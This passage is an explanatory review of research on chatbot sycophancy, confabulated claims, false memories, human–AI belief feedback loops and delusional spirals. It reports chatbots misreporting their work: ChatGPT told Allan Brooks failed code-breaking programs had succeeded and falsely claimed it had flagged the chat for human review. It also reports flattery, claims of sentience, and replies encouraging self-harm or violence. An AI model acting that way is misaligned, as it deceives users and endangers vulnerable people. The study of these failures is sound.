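Little depended on those choices, and some people may have kept quiet out of politeness. But the effect also appears with political opinions. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Hall and colleagues secretly reversed some of the answers people had given to a survey, then showed them the altered version. People corrected about half of the changes, but their attitudes still shifted towards the false answers, and the shift remained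 a week later. It was considerably larger among people who were asked to give arguments for the altered answers. The pattern held in two experiments, with 140 and 232 people.

Confabulating a reason can change the attitude it was meant to explain. Tomaino describes a similar process in people who argue for a position they already hold. A chatbot could accidentally prompt such confabulation. If its memory wrongly records that a manager opposes flexible hours and it asks her why, she may make up reasons and come to hold that view. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments used card tricks and altered surveys. But models already misremember what users have told them.

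### False memories from a chatbot interview

People can also confabulate about events they witnessed. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. One group then answered questions in a written survey, another talked to a chatbot with a fixed script, and a third talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4. A control group had no interview. Five of the 25 questions were misleading. One mentioned the robbers' car, although they had arrived on foot.

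The GPT-4 chatbot also confirmed people's answers, including wrong ones, and elaborated on them. It misled people on 36% of the misleading questions. They formed about three times as many false memories as the control group and 1.7 times as many as the people who took the survey. A week later they still had almost as many false memories, and they remained more confident in them than the control group was in its own.

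The researchers wrote the misleading questions and told the chatbot to reinforce the answers, so 36% is not an estimate of what ordinary chatbots do. Leading questions from police officers can also create false memories. The comparison with the survey is more informative because both groups received the same misleading questions. It suggests that agreeable feedback creates additional false memories, but the GPT-4 group also had a conversation, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of conversing.

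### Can a person hallucinate with a chatbot?

In the robbery experiment, the question, the witness's answer and the chatbot's confirmation all contributed to the false memory. Osler argues that it is a mistake to look for the error in such cases only in the machine or only in the person. In a 2026 *Philosophy & Technology* paper, Osler proposes that people can "hallucinate with" AI. The term is deliberately loose and mainly covers false beliefs, memories and stories about oneself.

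The argument starts from distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can extend across a person and the things they use to think. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers give the example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook to find a museum. They consider the notebook part of his memory because it does the same job. For Osler, a tool becomes more a part of a person's thinking the more easily they can reach it, the more they trust it and the more closely it fits them. A chatbot with a memory feature can rate highly on all three. Osler holds that if the chatbot adds a made-up "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" to Otto's list of favourites and generates a picture of him there, the process of remembering has itself gone wrong.

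In other cases the falsehood begins with the user. Jaswant Singh Chail believed he was a Sith assassin from Star Wars and told his Replika chatbot, Sarai, that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Sarai replied "That's very wise" and told him he was well trained. On Christmas Day 2021 he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Clinicians later judged that he was suffering from psychosis. Sarai's quoted replies were sycophantic but contained little confabulation of the kind that misled Otto.

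Osler's explanation is that Sarai helped Chail record and develop his plans, as a journal might, and also seemed to be someone else who shared his reality. People ordinarily check what is real by asking others, and Sarai kept confirming Chail's version. Osler speculates that this helped Chail to act, since most people with delusions do not act on them. One case can't show that, because nobody knows what he would have done without the chatbot.

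We can say that a chatbot reinforced and elaborated Chail's false belief without claiming that the delusion was partly located in the chatbot. Osler is right that "reinforced" alone leaves something out, because it suggests only growing confidence, and a chatbot can also add details, plans and justifications that change the belief. But a standard objection to theories of extended mind, associated with the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that something can influence a person's thinking without being part of it. Osler accepts that the main lessons still hold if the reader rejects distributed cognition.

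The idea of social validation is more useful because researchers can test it. If Osler is right, the same affirming words should strengthen a belief more when they seem to come from a conversational partner than when they appear in a person's own notes. Cheng and colleagues' results are slight evidence against this, since approving replies did not change people's view of a quarrel more when they had a friendlier tone or were labeled as human. But all of their participants received a reply from someone or something else, so researchers still need to compare such replies with private notes.

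Osler also identifies a limit to what better fact-checking can achieve. If a user asks how to recover an inheritance that she says her mother has hidden in a Swiss vault, a chatbot usually cannot check whether the vault exists. It can question the story, but any advice it gives has to start from her account, so it could reinforce a false belief even if it never invented a fact itself.

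## How trust, confabulation and susceptibility can reinforce one another

Suppose the woman who believes in the Swiss vault asks her chatbot for a letter to the bank, and the chatbot cites an invented law that lets heirs open a relative's vault. She trusts the chatbot, so she doesn't look the law up. A week later she writes that she is legally entitled to the contents. The chatbot agrees and helps her plan a lawsuit. Its agreement makes her trust it more, so she is even less likely to check what it tells her next.

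Each step in this circle is plausible, but the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Trust reduces checking | Correlations, which conflict |
| An unchecked false claim shifts belief | Experiments with people |
| The user restates the belief to the model | Patterns over time in chat logs, no experiment |
| The model confirms the belief | Experiments with models |
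| Confirmation raises trust | Experiments with people, each covering one encounter |
| The whole circle, with the same people | Not shown |

### From trust to belief

The best evidence on checking comes from *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), which recorded what people did instead of asking them. The 199 participants were given six factual questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which answered three correctly and three incorrectly. A browser extension logged the other pages they opened. Ordinary websites were opened for every question by 82 participants, and 63 opened none. People who trusted chatbots more checked less and were more likely to agree with wrong answers, though they sent more messages to the chatbot they were supposed to be checking.

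However, Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the six questions. By then, people who had checked could have found that the chatbot was often wrong and trusted it less as a result. Low trust may therefore be a cause of checking, a result of it, or both.

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, most of them students, and found no correlation between trust and double-checking (0.01). It measured each with a single question. When Pyae excluded five people who had given the same answer to every item, the correlation became −0.12, but the margin of error still included zero. The survey could easily have missed a modest link. People may also misreport how often they check. In another survey, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), only 39 of roughly 1,000 respondents said they never verified a chatbot's answers, though only 14 said they always did.

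Checking a claim breaks the circle only if it turns up the truth. Ordinary web searches did not reliably turn it up in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, who had chosen questions on which search results were misleading too. The woman with the vault would probably have more success checking, since a false claim about Swiss law is fairly easy to refute.

There is much stronger evidence that false claims shift beliefs, including the experiments on conspiracy theories and on memories of a robbery. Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned people correct or incorrect chatbot answers, which they were free to check. The odds that a participant ended up with the right answer were about eight times higher when the chatbot was right. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning problems that invite a quick wrong answer. Faulty AI advice lowered their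 accuracy even under time pressure or with incentives. People who trusted AI more deferred to it more, but that is again a correlation. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) finds that wrong advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance, but leaves open whether trust is the reason. Seeing an answer on the screen may simply make it feel less risky to commit to one.

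### From belief back to trust

For this feedback loop to exist, a person must return to a belief because of what the chatbot said, and not only because they already held it. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers then estimated how much a message endorsing a delusion raised the odds of another, either from the same party or from the other.

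A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the person. The user's messages had a stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than the chatbot's had on the user (5.7 against 1.25 in log-odds), but the chatbot's effect lasted longer. Influence built up when new delusional messages arrived before the effect of earlier ones had faded. On average, though, the chatbot's messages were influenced most by its own earlier messages, so a false belief can persist in a conversation without the user restating it every time.

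This evidence is about timing, so it doesn't prove cause. If someone's condition was worsening for other reasons, delusional messages could have become more common from both the person and the chatbot. The participants also came mainly from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the estimates don't describe ordinary users.

Models' tendency to confirm a user's belief is much easier to test, and the experiments on repeated challenges and stored profiles have already shown it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which models agreed 64% of the time on average when a user simply stated a wrong answer. The rate ranged from 47% to 95% across seven model families.

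The evidence that confirmation increases trust comes mainly from the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people trusted an approving adviser more than a disapproving one. According to United Nations University, participants rated the two as equally objective, so they apparently didn't take the approval for flattery, which they might have discounted. The feedback loop would be complete if the extra trust made people check the advice less the next time, but nobody measured whether it did.

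These studies involved different people, tasks and models, so multiplying their effects together would be a mistake. The people who trust a chatbot most after it takes their side in a quarrel may not be the ones who accept its legal advice without checking it.

### Meeting in the middle or making an error worse

Even if every link holds, an error need not grow, because two parties that influence each other may just converge. A simplified model, invented for this purpose and not fitted to data, illustrates the difference between convergence and a growing error.

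Let *p* be the person's position and *m* the chatbot's. In each round the person moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the chatbot, and the chatbot moves a fraction *b* of the way towards the person:

new *p* = *p* + *a*(*m* − *p*)

new *m* = *m* + *b*(*p* − *m*)

As long as *a* and *b* are small, the two meet at (*b* × starting *p* + *a* × starting *m*) / (*a* + *b*), which is between their starting points and closer to that of whichever moves less. For example, suppose the manager's support for a four-day week starts at 80 out of 100 and the chatbot's at 40. If she moves 5% of the way toward the chatbot's position each round and it moves 20% of the way toward hers, they meet at 72.

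If the evidence justifies 50, her error has fallen from 30 points to 22, while the chatbot's has risen from 10 to 22. Convergence can therefore make a party that was nearly right more wrong, but it can't push either party's error above the larger of the two starting errors. When a person debates a language model, they will often meet closer to the person's starting view. GPT-4o moved further than its human opponents in the debates run by Jiang and colleagues, and *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) also finds that language models change their stated beliefs more than people do.

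For an error to grow, at least one side has to overstate it. Suppose the person's error is *e* and the chatbot replies with a position that is wrong by *g* times as much. The person adopts a fraction *a* of the difference, while checking, second thoughts or other people's objections remove a fraction *c* of the original error. After one round,

new error = *e* × [1 + *a*(*g* − 1) − *c*].

With *g* = 5, *a* = 0.1 and no correction (*c* = 0), the error is multiplied by 1.4 each round, so an error of 3 points becomes 16 after five rounds. If *c* is 0.5 and the other values stay the same, the factor is 0.9, and the error shrinks to less than 2 points after five rounds. If the chatbot only repeats the error (*g* = 1), the error can't grow, however much the person trusts the chatbot.

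Confabulation can raise *g*, because invented evidence makes a claim look stronger than it did when the user stated it. Susceptibility is *a*, and checking contributes to *c*. Trust may affect both *a* and *c*. If it raised *a* from 0.1 to 0.15 and lowered *c* from 0.5 to 0.3, the factor would rise from 0.9 to 1.3, and an error that had been shrinking would start to grow. Since confirmation may also raise trust, a conversation could begin with a factor below 1 and later rise above it.

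There is some evidence that language models exaggerate. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports that studies typically find human biases exaggerated in models' output. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that models were about as overconfident as people on questions they were certain about, but much more overconfident when they were less sure. People also act on such distortions. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries were more positive. These studies compare models with people in general or with a source text, so they don't show how far a chatbot overstates the beliefs of the user it is talking to.

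### The experiment with sad faces

The most direct test of amplification is *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), a series of experiments with 1,401 people in total. In the main experiment, a small bias passed from people to an AI system and then to other people.

Fifty participants each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were more sad, but participants chose "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays. It chose "sad" for 65% of them. The value *g* = 5 comes from this increase in bias from 3 to 15 percentage points.

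Fifty new participants then did the task, first alone and later with the network. In each of 300 rounds with the network, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. Their first answer matters most because it shows whether they had absorbed the network's bias. Participants chose "sad" 50% of the time when working alone. With the network, the share of first answers that were "sad" rose from 51% in the first block of rounds to 61% in the last.

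Glickman and Sharot ran the same chain with people in place of the network. A second group studied the first group's answers and then judged new arrays alone. They chose "sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more than the first group. A third group, who saw the second group's answers, did not become more biased. In another version, the researchers told participants that the network's answers came from a person, and in another they said that people's answers came from an AI system. The table gives the average increase in "sad" answers from participants' own baseline and how often participants changed an answer after a disagreement.

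| Real source | What participants were told | Increase in "sad" answers | Answers changed after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| AI | Person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11% |

People deferred to answers labelled as AI about a third of the time, even when the answers came from other people. But the label alone doesn't explain the bias they learned, because answers from a trained network produced more bias than answers from people under either label. Glickman and Sharot point out that a trained network is more consistent than a person, so its bias is easier to learn.

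On average, participants moved towards the answers they saw but never became more biased than those answers. Those who saw the network's answers reached 61%, compared with the network's 65%, and those who saw human answers labelled as AI reached just under 55%, compared with 55% in the answers themselves. Training the network was the only step in this chain that made the bias larger than it was in the source.

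### Why the network overstated the bias

The researchers suspected that inconsistent answers were responsible, so they trained the same kind of network on other sets of labels.

| Training labels | Bias in the labels | Bias of the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct, except for 3% switched to "sad" | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers, 63% of them correct | 3 points | 15 points |
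| Random, with slightly more "sad" than "happy" | 3 points | 50 points |

With random labels, the faces contain no information about the right answer, so the network does best by labeling every array "sad", the more common label, which is right 53% of the time. Participants' answers were noisy enough to push the network partway toward this strategy. Clean labels with the same bias produced no amplification.

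The overstatement ranged from none to about seventeenfold, depending on the data, so the figure of five may not apply to chatbots. They learn from far more varied text and may exaggerate for other reasons, such as raters' preference for agreement.

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were moving to the right, with help from three simple algorithms in turn. The accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Another algorithm, which overestimated by 25 points on average, raised their own bias from 0.6 points to 2.7. They therefore took on about 8% of its error, close to the 0.1 in the illustration. Both effects grew over time in follow-up experiments with 50 people each. The two algorithms had equally large effects, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

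A third experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. After seeing these images, participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of rounds, up from 32%. Participants who saw abstract patterns instead showed no significant change. The correct answer is less clear here than with the faces, but the experiment shows that a few minutes of viewing a real product's output can shift a social judgement.

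### One lap of the loop

The face experiment completed only one cycle of training and influence. The bias grew from 3 points in the first group to 11 in the third group's last block, but the researchers did not train another network on the third group's answers to see whether the bias grew again. Hopkins and colleagues describe the work as evidence that AI amplifies biases over repeated feedback, which is accurate if feedback means repeated exposure to one fixed network, but not if it means repeated cycles of training and influence.

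The bias could not have kept growing at the same rate, because a second network that multiplied an 11-point bias by five would be wrong by 55 points, and the maximum is 50. A second network might also exaggerate the bias less than the first, if people who have learned from an AI system answer more consistently than those who haven't.

Members of the first group also became less biased with no AI involved, choosing "sad" 57% of the time in their first block and 52% afterwards. The network learned from all of their answers, including the more biased early ones. A system trained only on the later answers would have had less bias to exaggerate.

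Glickman and Sharot repeated parts of the work themselves, including the Stable Diffusion experiment, but no independent team appears to have repeated the full chain. They also leave open how long the effects last.

### Closed loops with language models

In a later study that came closer to a conversation, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to work out a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 what they thought the rule was and how sure they were, and the chatbot gave them another example.

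| How the chatbot chose or presented examples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Sets that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Told to be enthusiastic and agreeable | 11.8% |
| Sets that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instruction | 5.9% |

If someone guesses "numbers that go up by two", the example 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the real rule, so it doesn't show which is right. The ordinary chatbot, which was not told to please people, did as badly as the one told to confirm their guesses, and it raised their confidence by a similar amount. Random examples, chosen without regard to the guess, led to five times as many discoveries of the rule. The difference between confirming and contradicting examples was not statistically significant, so the safest comparison is with the random examples.

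People in this experiment became more confident in roughly the same wrong idea, but their errors did not get larger. The illustrative model leaves out this change in confidence because it includes only the size of an error. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even perfectly rational users would become more confident if they treated the examples as independent evidence.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, analyse a similar mistake among many users of one model. Each user makes noisy measurements of some quantity and combines them with the model's estimate, while the model learns from what the users report. The users treat the model as an independent source, although its estimate already contains their own. If there are *N* − 1 users, the model gives each user's report a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the model a weight of λ₂, the group fails to settle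 on the truth when

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

Above that threshold, confidence grows so fast that early measurement errors keep their influence and new evidence has almost no effect. This happens even though nobody in the model exaggerates or lies. With 100 users, weights just over 0.1 are enough. With a single user, the product of the two weights must exceed 1, so at least one side must trust the other more than itself. The model keeps the weights fixed, but the researchers acknowledge that people may trust a source less when it speaks for a larger group, and that fact-checking works against this effect.

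They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. The copies held opinions taken from Reddit and repeatedly consulted another copy that had read everyone's views. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme of the scale, which simple averaging would not produce. However, the group received no new evidence, and the simulation would overstate the loop's strength if the copies changed their minds more readily than real people do.

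Qiu and colleagues found mixed signs of a loop in a year of real ChatGPT conversations. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages declined over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Variety turned downward when new versions of the models arrived, but the researchers say they aren't certain why.

*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests a possible remedy in a simulation where a model's report goes to simulated people who relay it back as if it were news. Its method reduced the average number of relays over three rounds from 5.4 to 4.5 for one model and from 5.0 to 4.3 for another. But the researchers set the rule that more trust leads to more relaying, so the simulation can't show whether real people behave that way.

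Evidence from real decisions is divided. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* describes hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), by contrast, compared the errors of human forecasters with those of language models across categories of questions. Before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns of error had a correlation of 0.87, presumably because the models had learned from the same writing that shaped the forecasters' views. The correlation then fell to −0.28, though it should have stayed high or risen if forecasters had absorbed the models' biases. This doesn't prove that the forecasters resisted, because the mix of questions may have changed. Forecasters also eventually learn whether they were right, unlike most people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel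 or a lawsuit.

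## Delusional spirals in long conversations

For three weeks in May 2025, Allan Brooks believed he had discovered a kind of mathematics powerful enough to take down the internet. Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living near Toronto, had no history of mental illness. He came to the belief during about 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT. This was a delusional spiral, a long conversation in which a user grows steadily more confident of a false belief. His case is unusually well documented because he gave journalists the whole transcript.

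### Three weeks with ChatGPT

DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, traces the episode to Brooks asking ChatGPT to explain pi after his son showed him a video about it. The conversation drifted into physics. When Brooks said that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Eight hours after his first question, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

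Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote real programs to break the encryption that protects online payments. The programs made little progress, but ChatGPT reported that they had succeeded, and Brooks lacked the expertise to notice the error. The false result also made the matter more urgent, since anyone who could break this encryption ought to warn people. ChatGPT drafted messages for him to send to security agencies and experts. Almost nobody replied, and ChatGPT told him this was because his findings were so serious.

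Brooks had doubts throughout and asked the same chatbot for a reality check more than 50 times. He stopped believing the theory only when he described it to Google's Gemini, which he used for work, and Gemini put the chance of it being true near zero. He confronted ChatGPT again, and after a long exchange it wrote that the discoveries weren't real.

Gemini may have been right because it was starting a new conversation. The reporters later gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts from the ChatGPT conversation, each under 20 messages long, and asked them to write the next reply. Both went along with the story much as ChatGPT had. This small, informal test suggests that the text already in the conversation mattered more than the choice of chatbot.

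Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, also studied the transcript. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that ChatGPT told Brooks after the collapse that it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI. Adler found the claim so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether the feature existed, and the company confirmed that it didn't. He then ran classifiers that OpenAI had published, and Futurism reports that they labeled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement". OpenAI had withdrawn an especially flattering update of GPT-4o before the conversation about pi began, so that update can't be the whole explanation. The company told Nolan that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

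### A delusion shared with a machine

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) argued in *Technological folie à deux* that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. *Nature Mental Health* published the paper in 2026.

Dohnány and colleagues argue that people prefer information that fits their existing beliefs and readily treat a fluent chatbot as someone who understands them, while the chatbot tends to agree and take on whatever role the conversation suggests. A user voices a suspicion, and the chatbot supports it with the apparent authority of an impartial expert. The user comes back with a stronger version, which becomes part of the context for the next reply. The researchers expect the risk to be greatest for people who form confident beliefs on little evidence,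 which is common in psychosis, and for isolated people who have few others to check their beliefs with. Two of the researchers work in British mental health clinics and report seeing similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania.

The researchers also ran 300 simulated conversations, in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worried employee and another played the chatbot. Each conversation lasted ten turns and began with the employee asking whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch. They varied how paranoid the employee was at the start and gave the chatbot one of six characters, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A separate copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. Paranoia in the employee's messages predicted paranoia in the chatbot's next message (coefficient 0.45), and the chatbot's paranoia predicted the employee's (0.37).

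These simulations are weak evidence about people, as Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge. The same model wrote and rated both sides of the conversations, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to encourage the paranoia. The two positive coefficients don't establish amplification either, because they would also appear if the two sides were only converging. The simulations still suggest that GPT-4o-mini picks up a user's paranoia when it should stay steady.

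### How a rational user can spiral

Dohnány and colleagues attribute spirals partly to biases in human reasoning. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user without those biases, who updates her beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and finds that she can still spiral.

In their example, the user wants to know whether vaccines are safe. They are, but she starts out 50% sure. Each round of conversation has four steps:

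1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she will say so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of being reassuring and a 2/5 chance of being alarming. If vaccines were dangerous, these chances would be the other way round.
3. The bot reports one fact. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
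4. The user updates her belief, assuming that the bot is impartial.

Suppose the bot reports a severe allergic reaction. The likelihood ratio for an alarming fact is

(3/5) / (2/5) = 3/2,

so the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous rise by half. A reassuring fact divides the odds by the same amount. Only the difference between the two counts matters, and after *n* net alarming reports her odds have gone from 1 to (3/2)ⁿ. Chandra and colleagues call a spiral catastrophic if she becomes 99% confident of the falsehood, which requires odds of 99 to 1. Eleven net confirmations give odds of 86.5, or 98.9% confidence. Twelve give odds of 129.7, or 99.2%.

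An impartial bot will rarely take her that far. Three in five of its reports are reassuring, so after 100 rounds she will have heard, on average, 20 more reassuring reports than alarming ones. The chance that alarming reports ever get 12 ahead is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

A sycophantic bot's reports depend on what the user says. If she hears a few alarming facts early on, she is more likely to voice alarm, and the bot is then more likely to report something alarming. The bot isn't trying to convince her that vaccines are dangerous, and it would have confirmed that they are safe just as readily if her early opinions had happened to go that way.

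Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot even when the bot was sycophantic 10% of the time. When it was always sycophantic, half of the simulated users became 99% sure of the falsehood. Bots that made things up at random, rather than to match the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals than sycophantic ones, so false information alone doesn't explain the result.

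The researchers then tested two remedies. In one, they restricted the bot to true facts, and in the other, they told the user that the bot might be sycophantic.

| Bot | User | Catastrophic spirals |
|---|---|---|
| May invent facts | Thinks the bot is impartial | Increase with sycophancy, up to half of users |
| Reports only true facts | Thinks the bot is impartial | Fewer, but still increase with sycophancy |
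| May invent facts | Knows it may be sycophantic | Far fewer, but above the impartial level when π is between 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Reports only true facts | Knows it may be sycophantic | Fewer than for an unsuspecting user, but above the impartial level when π is 0.2 or more |

The truthful bot can still mislead because it has two facts to choose from. The chance that at least one of them is alarming is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%, so the bot can usually support a false opinion without lying. If it always does so when it can, then once the user is more than about 71% confident that vaccines are dangerous, its true reports will on average make her more confident still. Three more alarming reports than reassuring ones are enough to raise her confidence from 50% to 77%.

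The informed user has to work out how sycophantic the bot is while also working out the truth about vaccines. If the bot nearly always flatters her, its reports match her opinions too well, so she stops trusting them and remains unsure. Occasional flattery is harder to detect. Selective truths are also harder to detect than invented claims, and the truthful bot was more effective at causing spirals in informed users than the bot that made things up.

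Real users have suspected a chatbot of sycophancy and kept talking to it. Chandra and colleagues cite Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. On a chatbot's advice, Torres took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

Chandra and colleagues present their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That limit applies only within the conversation, because she has no friends, search engine or second chatbot to consult. She also starts by giving the falsehood a 50% chance of being true, which makes spirals easier. If she started at one in a thousand, she would need 29 net confirmations to reach 99%, and she would nearly always begin by stating the truth, which the bot would then confirm. The researchers note that a more sceptical starting point lowers the rate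 of spirals.

It seems very unlikely that Brooks initially gave himself even odds of breaking the internet's encryption. He seems to have come to believe he could do it by accepting a series of smaller claims, each of which made the next more plausible. The simulation leaves out this progression because it contains only one claim.

### Four paths of influence

Mehta and colleagues used the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions to trace four paths by which one delusional message can make a later one more likely. Each effect shrinks by a constant proportion with every turn taken by the party it influences, and its half-life is the number of those turns it takes to halve.

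| Path | Initial strength (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) | Average influence across the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The half-lives correspond to decay rates of 1.51 per turn for the user's influence on the chatbot and 0.86 for the chatbot's influence on the user. The two effects are therefore equal after *n* turns, where

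5.68 × e^(−1.51*n*) = 1.25 × e^(−0.86*n*)

*n* = ln(5.68 / 1.25) / (1.51 − 0.86) ≈ 2.3.

From the third reply onwards, a chatbot's delusional message influences the user more than a user's delusional message influences the chatbot, but both effects are small by then. In the published equations, a delusional message from the user multiplies the odds that the chatbot's next reply is delusional by about 3.5, while one from the chatbot multiplies the odds that the user's next message is delusional by 1.7. By the third reply, these multipliers have fallen to 1.06 and 1.10.

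A single delusional message from the user has more total effect on later replies than one from the chatbot. The chatbot's average influence is higher because it sent more than twice as many delusional messages, 59,822 compared with the user's 27,677. That difference in averages is uncertain because the margins of error overlap.

Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot's influence on itself to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the push has ended. They estimate that, for a typical participant, a chatbot's message has about a 7% chance of being delusional when nothing delusional has come before. After a long unbroken run of delusional messages, the chatbot's influence on itself alone would raise that chance to about 81%. By the same calculation, the user's influence on themselves would raise the chance that a user's message is delusional from 5% to 50%.

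The mechanism is probably the same as when a model wrongly says a prime number isn't prime, then invents factors to support its answer. If Mehta and colleagues are right, making chatbots less agreeable would not be enough, because a chatbot also has to recover from what it has already written. Starting a new conversation would remove the old replies, unless a memory feature brought some of them back. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed Brooks's transcript, suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats was making such conversations worse.

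### Weaknesses in the chat-log evidence

The logs come from conversations that had already gone wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong in the same way. Ten of the participants mostly used GPT-4o and one mostly used GPT-5. The researchers don't know which models the other eight used.

When the labelling model flagged a user's message as delusional, human raters agreed about two-thirds of the time. The model read the three previous messages before judging each message, so one delusional message could have made the next few look delusional too. That would appear in the statistics as influence.

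Another problem is that the statistical model allows for differences between people but not between one person's conversations. If somebody discussed a cosmic theory in one chat and recipes in another, the chatbot's messages would be delusional throughout the first and sensible throughout the second. Consistency that comes from the topic could then look like the chatbot's influence on itself, so that influence may be weaker than it appears.

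Even with accurate labels, timing alone could not establish cause. The researchers could not ethically run the experiment that would settle the question, because it would involve inducing delusions in people.

### What the chatbots wrote

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined the content of what appears to be the same collection of logs. They defined 28 categories, such as declaring romantic interest or claiming to be sentient, and used a Gemini model to apply them to 391,562 messages. In a test sample, the model's labels matched the majority label from human annotators 78% of the time.

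More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained some form of sycophancy, but the most harmless form counted was summarizing what the user had said, which good listeners also do. The 37.5% of messages that described the user or their ideas as having grand significance are more telling. One chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multi-billion-dollar IP". In 21% of messages, the chatbot presented itself as sentient.

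About half of the logs involved delusions about pseudoscientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved a belief that the AI was conscious. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a living version of one of the characters. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within three messages, and about four times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

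Conversations also lasted longer after a declaration of romantic interest. On average, more than twice as many messages followed one as followed other messages at the same relative position in a conversation. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, but people who were already deeply involved may also have been more likely to express or invite affection.

The most serious failures concerned self-harm and violence. Two researchers checked by hand every message that the model had flagged as expressing such thoughts, and confirmed 69 about suicide or self-harm and 82 about violence towards others. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of the first group, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%. It discouraged violence in only 17% of the second group, and the paper gives two different figures for how often it encouraged violence,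 17% and 33%. One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot, though the logs can't show whether a different reply would have prevented the death.

### Tests of newer models

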